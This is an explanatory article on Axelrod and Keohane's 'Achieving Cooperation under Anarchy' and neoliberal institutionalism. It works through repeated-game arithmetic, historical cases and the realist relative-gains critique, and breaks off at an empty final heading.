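# Axelrod and Keohane's "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy" and the theory of international cooperation

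## How can states cooperate with no government above them?

"Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy" is an essay on international relations by two American political scientists, Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan and Robert Keohane of Harvard. It came out in October 1985 in the quarterly journal World Politics (1985). Its subject is an old problem: no authority above states can make them keep their promises to one another, and yet a good deal of cooperation takes place. Axelrod and Keohane explained much of the pattern by how far the states' interests overlap, how heavily expected later dealings weigh on them now, and how many states take part. The essay became a standard text of neoliberal institutionalism, the theory that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy and that institutions help them do so. (The theory has no connection with neoliberal economics.)

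Axelrod and Keohane had each published a book on the subject the year before. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, reported on computer tournaments in which a simple strategy of returning like for like beat more elaborate ones. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that countries could keep cooperating in economic affairs even as American dominance declined. Their joint essay concluded a symposium of nine papers, six of them case studies that ranged from the outbreak of war in 1914 to the rescheduling of government debts. Kenneth Oye, in the introduction, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, set the question for all the contributors: why does cooperation emerge in some cases and not in others, when all lack a central authority?

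The contributors were answering realism, the view that anarchy makes cooperation rare and fragile. Thomas Hobbes reasoned similarly in the seventeenth century, arguing that selfish people could not cooperate without a strong government over them, and states have no such government. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a policy that would work well if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not, so even states that all want to keep things as they are can end up worse off than they need to be. The "security dilemma" makes cooperation harder still, because many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

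### Anarchy, cooperation and harmony

Anarchy here means the absence of a common government over states, not disorder. Oye notes that arms control, tariff truces and financial rescues happen under anarchy, as do wars and arms races.

Keohane uses "cooperation" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech does. He defines it as actors adjusting their behaviour, through policy coordination, to what others want or what they expect others to want. The definition presupposes actual or potential conflict, since otherwise nobody would need to adjust. He calls the situation harmony when each state's policies automatically help the others, even if made without regard for their interests, and discord when policies clash and nobody tries to adjust them.

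Trade among friendly countries shows why Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Even when trade brings overall benefits, harmony doesn't follow automatically, because imports hurt particular industries. Those industries ask their governments for protection, which pushes the costs of adjustment onto foreigners. Discord follows unless governments negotiate. The realist Kenneth Waltz had written that "in anarchy there is no automatic harmony". Keohane agrees, but replies that this leaves open whether states will cooperate. Cooperation in this sense doesn't require goodwill or equality, since states can use threats as well as promises to get others to adjust their policies.

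### Four games

The contributors used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when states will adjust to one another. In the simplest games, each of two players either cooperates or defects, which means making the uncooperative move, such as cheating on an agreement. The four possible outcomes are usually written with a player's own move first, so DC means that the player defects while the other cooperates. How the players rank these outcomes, which Oye calls the payoff structure, determines what sort of problem they have.

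| Game | Ranking, best to worst | International example |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' Dilemma | DC > CC > DD > CD | Two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports |
| Stag Hunt | CC > DC > DD > CD | Disarmament among states that all prefer it to being armed |
| Chicken | DC > CC > CD > DD | A nuclear crisis in which each side wants the other to back down |
| Deadlock | DC > DD > CC > CD | An arms race that both sides prefer to arms control |

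The Prisoners' Dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get heavier sentences than if both had kept quiet. Axelrod sees the same structure in trade barriers. Each country is better off keeping its own barriers whatever the other does, but both would gain if both removed them. But the example depends on what governments believe. Oye observes that a pure economic liberal thinks openness is best regardless of what others do. Trade between two governments that believed this would be a case of harmony, and they would have nothing to negotiate.

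The Stag Hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so the only reason to defect is doubt about the others. Jervis applies the game to disarmament and adds that states have more cause for doubt than hunters do, because a neighbour that is content today may get new leaders or new ambitions tomorrow. Waltz had used Rousseau's story to show that states cannot realise their common interests under anarchy. Oye points out that Rousseau told it to show that people could cooperate for as long as a shared need lasted.

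In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. A collision is the worst outcome for both, so each has a reason to swerve but hopes the other will swerve first. A confrontation between nuclear powers has the same ranking of outcomes if each government would rather retreat than fight.

In Deadlock, by contrast, the players have no common interest to realise. Oye writes that if both the United States and the Soviet Union preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict between them was inevitable and the word "cooperation" did not apply. He repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that anyone who sees conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why states missed a chance to cooperate. The advice is good but hard to follow, because an outsider can see two states arming but not how they rank the alternatives.

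Officials occasionally write down how they rank the possible outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. It never mentioned the cooperative outcome, in which neither would build.

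### What repetition changes

In a Prisoners' Dilemma played only once, both players defect. The theory of cooperation starts from the fact that states usually expect to deal with each other again. Axelrod wrote of the future casting a shadow back on the present, and "the shadow of the future" became the standard term for how much expected later dealings affect a present decision. The discount factor, δ, measures this effect as a number between 0 and 1, the value today of one unit of payoff received a round later. It is below 1 because players care less about distant rewards and because the relationship may end before the next round.

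Take the payoffs that Axelrod used: 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose that a state's partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, a strategy that game theorists call Grim Trigger. A state that stays honest gets 3 in every round. The value of that stream today is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

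3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The cheat gains 2 points in the present round and loses 2 points in each later round. At δ = 0.5, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one.

Grim Trigger is the harshest punishment available, but a much milder strategy won Axelrod's tournaments. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma and ran the fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random, against one another. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament, with sixty-two entries from six countries, and Tit for Tat won again. He attributed its success to four properties: it never defected first, it retaliated when provoked, it forgave after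 retaliating, and other players could easily understand it. But he also proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy, including Tit for Tat, is best against every opponent.

Because Tit for Tat returns to cooperation once the other player does, a cheat can also defect, cooperate while being punished, and then defect again. This yields payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 2/3. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, restates the general rule that δ must be at least the larger of two fractions, which with these payoffs are (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 and (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. Tit for Tat's milder punishment therefore requires more patient players.

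Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation at a lower δ than any other strategy, but it came 52nd of the 62 entries in the second tournament. A single exploratory defection by the other player ended cooperation for the rest of the game, and a single misreading of an innocent move would do the same. This is a serious drawback for governments, which often misread each other.

### Cheating that stays hidden

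Both calculations assume that the victim notices a defection at once and retaliates in the next round. Oye warns that governments may be unable to detect one another's arms control violations or indirect export subsidies. They also do not always agree on what counts as a violation. He argues that if states cannot reliably detect defection, the link between present conduct and later reprisals weakens.

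The same payoffs show roughly how much the speed of detection matters. If a cheat collects 5 points a round for m rounds before its partner finds out and stops cooperating for good, cheating is worth 5(1 − δ^m)/(1 − δ) + δ^m/(1 − δ). Honesty matches or beats that only when δ^m ≥ 0.5, which is the earlier condition when m = 1. If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, δ must be at least 0.71, and for four rounds at least 0.84. A government with a δ of 0.8 would keep a bargain if cheating were discovered after three rounds but break it if discovery took four.

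These numbers are only an illustration. Axelrod and Keohane's essay contains no such calculation, and analysts cannot directly measure a real government's δ. The example also assumes that the victim feels no losses until it discovers the cheating, which is plausible for a hidden stock of weapons but much less so for a tariff. Still, in real cases too, slower detection makes the same agreement harder to keep, even if neither side's interests have changed.

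The arithmetic also assumes that each round leaves the game unchanged, a condition Oye calls "quite restrictive". Yearly decisions about military budgets meet it fairly well, but a surprise attack when attackers have the advantage does not, because the victim may be unable to retaliate. Such a situation is close to a single round, however much the two governments value the future. States can sometimes turn one large round into many small ones. In Oye's example, dividing a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars into a series of deliveries and payments reduces each side's temptation to cheat.

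### Last rounds, Chicken and too many solutions

Repetition does not help if the players know when the game will end. In the last round, neither has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Since both expect this, cooperating in the second-to-last round cannot secure cooperation in the last, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the first.

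Oye accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much for states, because although every series of dealings ends eventually, governments seldom know when. His answer is persuasive for long relationships between secure states, but weaker where one side can see an end coming. Oye notes that leaders in their final term probably discount the future more heavily than leaders who expect re-election. Axelrod cites Julius Caesar's account of how Pompey's allies deserted him once they judged his prospects hopeless. When a partner looks close to collapse, future dealings with it are less likely, so δ falls.

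In Chicken, repetition can make cooperation harder. A driver who expects many more encounters has a reason to refuse to swerve now, because a reputation for never swerving may make the other driver give way later. In a Prisoners' Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, by contrast, defecting today makes the other player less likely to cooperate later. Oye thinks a credible policy of Tit for Tat could offset this incentive in Chicken, by making each driver expect a collision today to lead to further collisions. But carrying out that threat would hurt both drivers, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for each, and in a nuclear crisis there might be no later round in which to carry it out.

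A more general difficulty is that repeated games have many equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Two players who both use Tit for Tat are in equilibrium if δ is high enough. So are two players who always defect, whatever the value of δ, because cooperating with someone who never cooperates only loses points. At δ = 0.9, the Tit for Tat players earn 30 points each over time and the defectors earn 10, but neither defector can do better by changing strategy alone.

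Axelrod showed how a group could begin cooperating in a hostile world. Among players who always defect, at that same δ, a few newcomers using Tit for Tat do better than everyone else if even 5 per cent of their dealings are with one another. The model cannot show whether a government has cooperative partners within reach, which depends on history and geography.

The folk theorem, a result about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division of the gains that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Two patient governments facing a Prisoners' Dilemma may therefore settle into full cooperation, lasting hostility or a lopsided bargain in which one takes most of the benefit. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it will occur.

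## What did Axelrod and Keohane argue?

In "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy", Axelrod and Keohane compared the symposium's cases by their payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. They argued that these factors explain only part of what happened, because governments play several games at once and often try to change the game they are in.

### Payoffs and perceptions

Events that no government controls can change some payoffs. The depressions of 1873–1896 and the early 1930s led struggling firms to demand protection, which gave governments less reason to cooperate on trade. But a government acts on the payoffs it thinks it faces. "Perceptions define interests," Axelrod and Keohane write, so understanding how far two states' interests overlap requires understanding how their leaders came to see those interests.

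One example is the "cult of the offensive", the belief among many European soldiers and politicians before 1914 that attackers had the advantage in war. Even in small, neutral Belgium, a deputy chief of the general staff reportedly advised the king in early August 1914 to march on Cologne. Van Evera (1985), in *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914*, counts this belief among six misperceptions behind the war. Europeans also exaggerated their neighbours' hostility, the power of threats to intimidate opponents and the economic value of empire. They believed that war itself was beneficial and taught themselves mythical national histories.

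When leaders believe that attacking has the advantage over defending, defecting alone looks more rewarding and cooperating alone looks more dangerous. Two states that would be in a Stag Hunt if they judged the military balance correctly may therefore behave as if they were in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Leaders who think war is good for the nation may even prefer mutual defection to peace, as in Deadlock.

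Bringing in perceptions makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since an analyst can explain almost any failure afterwards by supposing that the leaders misperceived their situation. Van Evera guards against this by quoting what generals, officials and newspapers said before the war. However, he takes some of the German quotations from collections that Germany's enemies published during the war, including one that the US government printed in 1917. The editors of these collections had a strong motive to pick the most bloodthirsty passages.

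### July 1914 and the debt negotiations

Axelrod and Keohane divide the shadow of the future into four components: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when their behaviour changes.

In 1914 the time horizon was short. Some German leaders thought that a continental war would solve Germany's security problem permanently by redrawing the map of Europe. They expected that nobody would be left to retaliate effectively, so the prospect of retaliation could hardly deter them. The stakes were also irregular, because striking before the other side had mobilised seemed worth far more than any ordinary diplomatic move.

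The debt negotiations of the 1980s had a much longer horizon. Lipson (1985), in *Bankers' Dilemmas*, reports that developing countries paid nearly $40 billion in interest and principal in 1977 and four times as much in 1984. When a country could not pay on time, its creditors could reschedule the debt, usually by postponing repayment and lending more. Every rescheduling involved hundreds of banks, and each wanted the others to lend the new money while it reduced its own exposure. If enough banks had held back, the debtor would have defaulted and all the banks would have lost.

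The large banks cooperated anyway. Lipson attributes this partly to their daily dealings with one another, which let them return favours and punish obstruction. They also expected to stay in international lending permanently. Axelrod and Keohane add that the banks hoped for profitable business with Argentina, Brazil and Mexico later, and that this hope helped those countries in the negotiations. The debtors could have gained even more by promising future business to the banks that helped them, but such a promise was not credible because different leaders would be in office when it fell due.

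This contrast suggests why economic cooperation is often easier than military cooperation, even when the payoffs are similar. A country can rarely eliminate a trading partner in one move, so the partner can almost always retaliate. The two fields differ less clearly in information and feedback. The superpowers published exact counts of each other's missiles, while economists were still arguing about who had gained from the Tokyo Round, trade negotiations that had ended in 1979.

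### The sanctioning problem

Reciprocity is simplest between two players, because each knows who has cheated and whom to punish. Oye imagines the police questioning twenty prisoners instead of two, when one confession could convict them all. If one prisoner confessed, the others could retaliate only by confessing next time, which would hurt everyone and might end cooperation.

Axelrod and Keohane say a sanctioning problem arises when players cannot identify the defector, cannot aim retaliation at it, or are unwilling to take on the burden of punishing it.

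The bombings of American installations in Lebanon in 1983 illustrate the difficulty of identification. The United States did not know at the time who was responsible. Syria was the only state it could plausibly blame, but Syria denied involvement. An attack on Damascus might have widened the conflict without punishing the bombers.

The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, could not punish the English privateers, privately owned armed ships, that attacked its vessels. It retaliated instead against English merchants in its own towns, and the conflict escalated. *German Hanse and England*, a history thesis, describes a cycle of violence at sea that followed the English seizure of the Hanseatic salt fleet in 1449 and ended two decades later in a complete breakdown of diplomacy. The Hanseatic towns also disagreed among themselves. Lübeck stayed out of trade with England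 for a long time, while Cologne's merchants tried to dissociate themselves from the other Hanseatic traders in England.

Poor targeting was only part of the problem. Conybeare (1985), in *Trade Wars*, treats the conflicts between England and the Hanseatic League from 1300 to 1700 as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma that never developed into cooperation. He blames the costs of bargaining, economic recession and groups that used trade restrictions to shift income to themselves. The English Crown had its own motive, since taxes on trade supplied 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue. Conybeare also notes that he chose only cases in which trade wars happened, so they are weak evidence about why such wars begin.

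Britain's devaluation in 1931 illustrates how hard it can be to get any country to punish another. A cheaper pound hurt other countries, but no single government had enough reason to spend its own resources on changing British policy, because it would have made the whole effort itself and shared the benefit with the rest.

Even a quarrel between two states can raise these difficulties if they have allies. In July 1914 Austria wanted to punish Serbia for supporting revolutionaries inside its empire, but could not do so without threatening Russia, Serbia's protector. Russia had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, so its response also threatened Germany. Axelrod and Keohane think that a more precise Russian plan and more skilful Austrian leaders might have contained the crisis.

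### How the large banks divided up the game

Small banks had less to lose by refusing to join a rescheduling. Lipson writes that the toughest battles over new loans to Mexico were with banks in the southwestern United States. These banks already held bad energy loans, had few international ties and had lent to Mexico mostly to support local trade.

The large banks formed committees to negotiate with the debtor and then brought in the others through a hierarchy. In Axelrod and Keohane's account, each large bank took responsibility for several regional banks, which did the same for smaller ones. A small bank that refused to lend risked losing access to information and to profitable loans later. It also could not easily organise resistance with other small banks.

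Among 500 banks there are 124,750 possible pairs, but a hierarchy in which every bank except the top one answers to a single larger bank needs only 499 links. At each link, two banks that know each other can practise ordinary reciprocity.

Lipson describes a looser arrangement, in which the regional banks passed messages between the largest banks and the smaller ones but did not punish anyone. The pressure came from the large banks' domestic ties to the small ones, with occasional help from central banks. This makes the case weaker evidence about cooperation under anarchy, since an American bank that held out had a government above it and knew that officials wanted the deal to succeed.

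Governments can also make a game smaller by leaving players out. When worldwide cooperation on trade or money fails, they often turn to agreements between two countries or within a region. After 1931 Britain attached conditions to new loans and negotiated them country by country, which allowed a modest revival of international lending. Oye warns that smaller groups usually gain less from cooperating and often harm outsiders. The method also fails when everyone must take part, as in an embargo on military technology, because one seller can supply what all the others withhold.

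### Linked games

Most issues affect others, so a government can make its conduct on one depend on what its partners do on another. Oye suggests linking a decision that a government makes only once to dealings that continue. Suppose that a country could gain 10 points by a sudden devaluation, and that its partners could answer only by ending cooperation on trade. In the repeated game described earlier, losing cooperation costs 2 points a round. The threat deters devaluation if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which requires a δ of at least 0.83. If the partners can also end equally valuable cooperation on another issue, a δ of 0.71 is enough. (The numbers are illustrative.)

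Linkage can also do harm, and Axelrod and Keohane use Oye's distinction between backscratching and blackmailing to explain how. A backscratcher offers to refrain from doing something in its own interest in return for compensation. For example, a debtor that would be better off defaulting may offer to keep paying if its creditors give it new loans. If they refuse, it defaults, as it would have done without the offer.

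A blackmailer threatens to act against its own interest. For example, a debtor that would suffer from default may still threaten it to get better terms. If the creditors refuse and the debtor carries out the threat, both sides end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. If the creditors give in, money moves from them to the debtor, but the two sides together do not necessarily gain. In practice, creditors may find it hard to tell a blackmailer from a debtor that would benefit from default, because a blackmailer has every reason to pretend that it really would default.

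Governments also have to win agreement at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators settled some matters abroad before turning to Congress, which rejected part of what they had agreed. In the Tokyo Round they bargained with foreign governments and domestic interests at the same time, and Congress approved the results by large majorities. The administration that completed the Tokyo Round also reached the SALT II arms agreement with the Soviet Union but could not get it through the Senate.

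Cooperation in one game can make cooperation in another easier or harder. After 1945 the main industrial countries were military allies, which helped the United States persuade them to accept its preferred trade rules. In 1914, by contrast, stronger cooperation within each alliance weakened cooperation between the two. In quiet years a government could be loyal to its own alliance and still cooperate with members of the rival one. Once the crisis began, Germany's support for Austria, Russia's for Serbia and France's for Russia all meant defecting against the other side.

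### Where reciprocity goes wrong

Axelrod and Keohane recommend reciprocity, but they also describe three ways it can go wrong. One is an echo, in which two players use Tit for Tat, one defects once, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Differences in perception make such feuds more likely. Détente, the easing of Soviet-American tension in the 1970s, collapsed partly because each side thought the other was exploiting its restraint. Axelrod's remedy is to retaliate slightly less than in full, with nine-tenths of a tit for a tat, so that each retaliation is smaller than the last.

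Reciprocity can also give governments a reason to withhold concessions. A country may keep a tariff for years in the hope that others will offer something for its removal, even though abolishing it at once would raise the country's own income. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round tried to avoid this problem by cutting many tariffs by a common percentage instead of trading cuts item by item.

Bargains that depend on one another create a third problem. Suppose country A lowers its tariff on B's wheat in return for a concession, and then gives C an even lower rate. B's bargain has lost much of its value, so B wants to renegotiate, and the new terms may upset A's agreement with C. This happened often under the conditional form of the most-favoured-nation clause, which let A withhold from B what it had given C unless B made a concession in return. The unconditional form largely solved the problem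 by automatically giving the best rate to every partner covered by the clause.

The drawback of this solution is that, under the unconditional clause, a country can wait for others to make concessions in return for a tariff cut and then benefit from the cut without conceding anything itself. Conybeare cites the conflicts over the American Hawley-Smoot tariff in the 1930s as a case in which shared benefits of this kind discouraged cooperation. Negotiating with everyone at once reduces this problem but may take longer. The multilateral Kennedy Round lasted from 1963 to 1967, while the bilateral talks that preceded it took about a year.

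### What institutions do

Many of these remedies work only if governments share rules. An international regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given policy area. Keohane illustrates these elements with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade agreement. Its principles favoured open trade, its norms called for reciprocity and equal treatment, and more detailed rules applied these principles and norms to particular cases.

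Keohane explained the need for regimes by turning around an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can pay it, say, $15,000 to stop, and both gain. Coase showed that such bargains will always happen if legal rights are clear, everyone has full information and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane argued that none of these conditions holds in world politics, so states will miss many bargains that would benefit them all. Regimes are useful because they bring world politics a little closer to these conditions.

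In Keohane's theory, information is the most important thing regimes provide. He compares governments to buyers of used cars, who offer less than a good car is worth because they cannot tell it from a bad one. A government that cannot judge whether its partner will keep a promise will discount the promise or refuse the deal. Regimes set standards that governments can use to judge one another's conduct, and their secretariats may supply information to all members. Governments can then build reputations, and a good reputation makes later agreements easier to obtain.

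Regimes also connect present conduct with future dealings. Keohane imagines a GATT member whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want quotas on imports. If that were the only issue, the government might agree. But quotas would break GATT rules, and other members might respond by keeping out the country's semiconductors, so a small favour to one industry could hurt others.

None of this requires the regime itself to punish anyone. When Keohane wrote, GATT members had used the agreement's provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. He took some encouragement from the way governments cheated. The United States often protected its manufacturers by persuading exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", although import quotas needed no negotiation and would have brought the government or American firms more money. This suggests that the rules influenced American policy but did not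 stop protection.

Keohane thought that regimes survive partly because they are hard to build. Governments that have already set up rules, contacts and routines may keep them even when all would prefer different ones. He used this to explain why trade and monetary cooperation outlasted the American dominance that had helped create it.

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* combines Keohane's theory with Axelrod's. Axelrod had worked out what individual players' strategies would produce together, while Keohane had asked how rules changed each government's incentives. Together they argue that regimes support reciprocity by defining what counts as cooperation and making defection more damaging to a government's reputation. Keohane called his approach "institutionalist" in 1984, and it later became known as neoliberal institutionalism. Like realism, the approach assumed that states are self-interested.

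### The limits they conceded

Axelrod and Keohane describe governments as groping towards institutions by trial and error, and they list four ways these attempts fail. Many never get started. Before 1914 a series of conferences on arms control and international law changed little, and a conference at Genoa in 1922 failed to repair shaky monetary arrangements. Other agreements undermine themselves, as tariff bargains did when each one forced governments to renegotiate others. Successful arrangements can decay as governments look for loopholes. Under GATT, governments cut tariffs so far that they turned to other trade barriers. Outside events may make an institution obsolete, as the Depression did to the monetary rules of the 1920s.

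Axelrod and Keohane had no theory of when an institution would succeed. They thought a full account would have to combine Axelrod's way of reasoning with Keohane's, and acknowledged that nobody had yet done so with both formal rigour and broad evidence. Without such a theory, their framework explains why a past attempt failed better than it predicts whether a new one will work.

Axelrod and Keohane also warned that cooperation, as they defined it, is not necessarily good. Keohane had made the same point about regimes, some of which, such as cartels, exist to impose costs on outsiders. In the debt negotiations, for example, the banks cooperated with one another partly to get better terms from poorer countries. Debtor governments sometimes asked for a permanent forum to handle debt problems. According to Lipson, the creditors always refused because they feared that the debtors might control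 it and that it would encourage more requests to reschedule.

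## Do relative gains, force and hard bargaining defeat the theory?

Axelrod and Keohane shared the realists' premises but reached a more hopeful conclusion. Realists replied that the theory left out part of what states fear. Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) agreed that states worry about cheating, but argued that they also worry about a partner that keeps every promise and gains more from the deal, because that partner may later use its extra strength against them. Waltz had made the same point in 1979, when he wrote that insecure states must ask who will gain more, since the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

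### The partner's larger gain

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, which is always positive, measures how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the outcome's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco expected k to be lower between countries such as Canada and the United States, which no longer expect to fight each other, than between rivals.

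With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, since neither side is ahead. Defecting alone is now worth 5 + 5k instead of 5, because the defector also values its lead. Under Grim Trigger, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation is now (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k), which rises from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.78 at k = 1 and 0.86 at k = 2. States that are patient enough can still cooperate at any value of k.

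Unequal gains are more damaging. Suppose mutual cooperation gives one state 3 and its partner 5, while mutual defection gives each 1. If the first state puts weight k on the gap between their payoffs, it values mutual cooperation at 3 − 2k and prefers mutual defection when k exceeds 1. It is then in Deadlock, where patience and good monitoring don't help.

Grieco's formula fits his argument imperfectly. Joanne Gowa, another political scientist, had suggested in 1986 that a state may want to widen its lead over others. Grieco answered that some states do, but that all states are "defensive positionalists", which fear falling behind. Yet in his formula a lead raises a state's payoff as much as an equal lag lowers it. If a state minded only a lag, defecting alone would still be worth 5, and the required δ in the equal game would stay at 0.5 however large k was, so only the problem of unequal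 gains would remain.

States can sometimes solve that problem by sharing the gains differently. In the example, a transfer of 1 point would leave each side with 4. Grieco gives two real cases of such side-payments. Sweden tried to draw Norway into a proposed economic arrangement by offering most of the money for a Nordic development bank, and Italy and Ireland received subsidies for joining the European Monetary System. But an earlier European plan for monetary union broke down in the 1970s, partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much.

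Snidal's (1991) *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* showed that a concern for relative gains seriously impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less as more states compete. It also matters less if the original game was not a Prisoners' Dilemma. A simple example, which is not Snidal's own model, shows the effect of adding states. If a third state stays outside the deal and gets 1, the first state's 3 equals the average of the other two. If the first state compares itself with that average, it sees no gap and accepts the deal. With more outsiders, it is above the average.

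This works only if the state fears all the others about equally. A government with one dangerous neighbour will take little comfort from outpacing distant countries. Grieco, Powell and Snidal argued over such assumptions in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not rely on those Grieco had questioned.

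Keohane had conceded in 1984 that relative gains could obstruct cooperation, but only where states pursued "positional" goods such as status. Grieco sought to refute this by studying trade among rich Western allies, where realism was least likely to succeed. He and Michael Mastanduno, who studied trade between America and Japan, found governments bargaining hard for advantage. But in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon found little evidence that these governments feared military threats or economic extortion, and Keohane had made a similar criticism in 1993. A government may bargain hard simply because it wants a larger share for its own firms, as any self-interested bargainer would.

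### When force is possible

Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, shifted the argument from what states want to what they can do to one another. In a model he published in 1991, states care only about their own gains, but they can fight after dividing the benefits of cooperation. If states lose little by fighting, the one that gained more can profit by attacking. The other foresees this and refuses the unequal deal, even though it does not object to inequality itself. If they would lose too much by fighting, the same two states can cooperate.

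On this view, k in Grieco's formula depends on military conditions. Powell developed the point in a review essay, *Anarchy in International Relations Theory* (1994). *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, explains that Powell thought the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on how secure it is, so the worry itself needs explaining.

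Powell answers Grieco, but his argument creates a difficulty for Axelrod and Keohane. Tit for Tat deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. Fearon therefore treats relative gains as a commitment problem. The state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself not to demand more later, and its weakened partner may be unable to retaliate effectively. He adds that the problem should block a deal only if the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present balance of power. Realists had not explained when states would be unable to do this.

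Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Repetition lets them hold their arms below the level they would otherwise choose, because each knows that the other will answer a build-up with one of its own. But they can reduce their arms only to levels at which neither would gain by building up and attacking. When both have few weapons, a fairly small build-up could give one of them enough superiority to attack and win, and it would face no later punishment. Axelrod and Keohane's mechanism can therefore sustain arms reductions, but the use of force that realists fear limits how far those reductions can go.

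Keohane drew a similar conclusion about the two theories. In 1995, he and Lisa Martin claimed that by specifying when institutions help, "institutionalist theory shows under what conditions realist propositions are valid". The 2024 essay objects that Keohane and Martin list what institutions can do, such as providing information and making commitments more credible, without explaining why they succeed in some cases and fail in others. The objection is fair, but realists who explain conflict by anarchy have the same problem, because anarchy is constant and so can't explain why conflict varies.

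### Bargaining first, then enforcement

Fearon's 1998 article concerns a more ordinary obstacle, which is that governments must agree on a treaty's terms before they can enforce it. They can nearly always write the treaty in several ways, and they disagree about which is best. A table of four outcomes leaves this choice out because it has only one cell for mutual cooperation.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals, x and y, and both prefer either deal to none. A deal z gives the first state z per unit of time and the second state 1 − z. Since x is larger than y, the first state prefers x and the second prefers y. In a trade negotiation, x might include a concession by the second state that y leaves out. Each state decides how long to hold out, and while both hold out, they bear the costs of having no agreement, c₁ and c₂. The first to give in accepts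 the other's preferred deal. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

In the second phase the states play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, with the chosen deal as the payoff for mutual cooperation. A cheat receives a larger payoff, a, until its partner detects the cheating and responds, which takes a time Δ. Both then defect for good. Fearon uses a discount rate, r, where a low r means a long shadow of the future. The first state will keep the deal if

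rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)]

and a matching condition, with c₂ and 1 − z, holds for the second. Patience and quick detection make the left side small. The right side is larger when the deal is good for the state or when it would suffer badly without one. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce, since the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. Up to this point Fearon agrees with Axelrod and Keohane.

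The bargaining depends on what the states expect in the second phase. If neither deal would hold, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, and if only one would hold, they have nothing to argue about. If both would hold, whoever wins the standoff gains x − y for as long as cooperation lasts, a prize worth (x − y)/r today. As r falls the prize grows, while another month of delay costs relatively less. Both states therefore hold out longer. In equilibria with some delay, the average time to agreement, once neither side has conceded at the outset, is

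(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Fearon gives an example in which winning is worth 20 per cent more than conceding and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, the states take a year on average to agree and have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within the first year. If the discount rate is 5 per cent, the formula gives an average of two years and a 39 per cent chance of agreement in the first.

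The result is less general than the formula implies. In more efficient equilibria, one side may concede immediately. Fearon's model also allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise. When bargainers can offer any compromise and know how much delay would harm each side, the standard models predict immediate agreement. Uncertainty can cause delay again, because a state that can tolerate waiting may be able to prove it only by waiting.

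### Dulles's memorandum and the trade rounds

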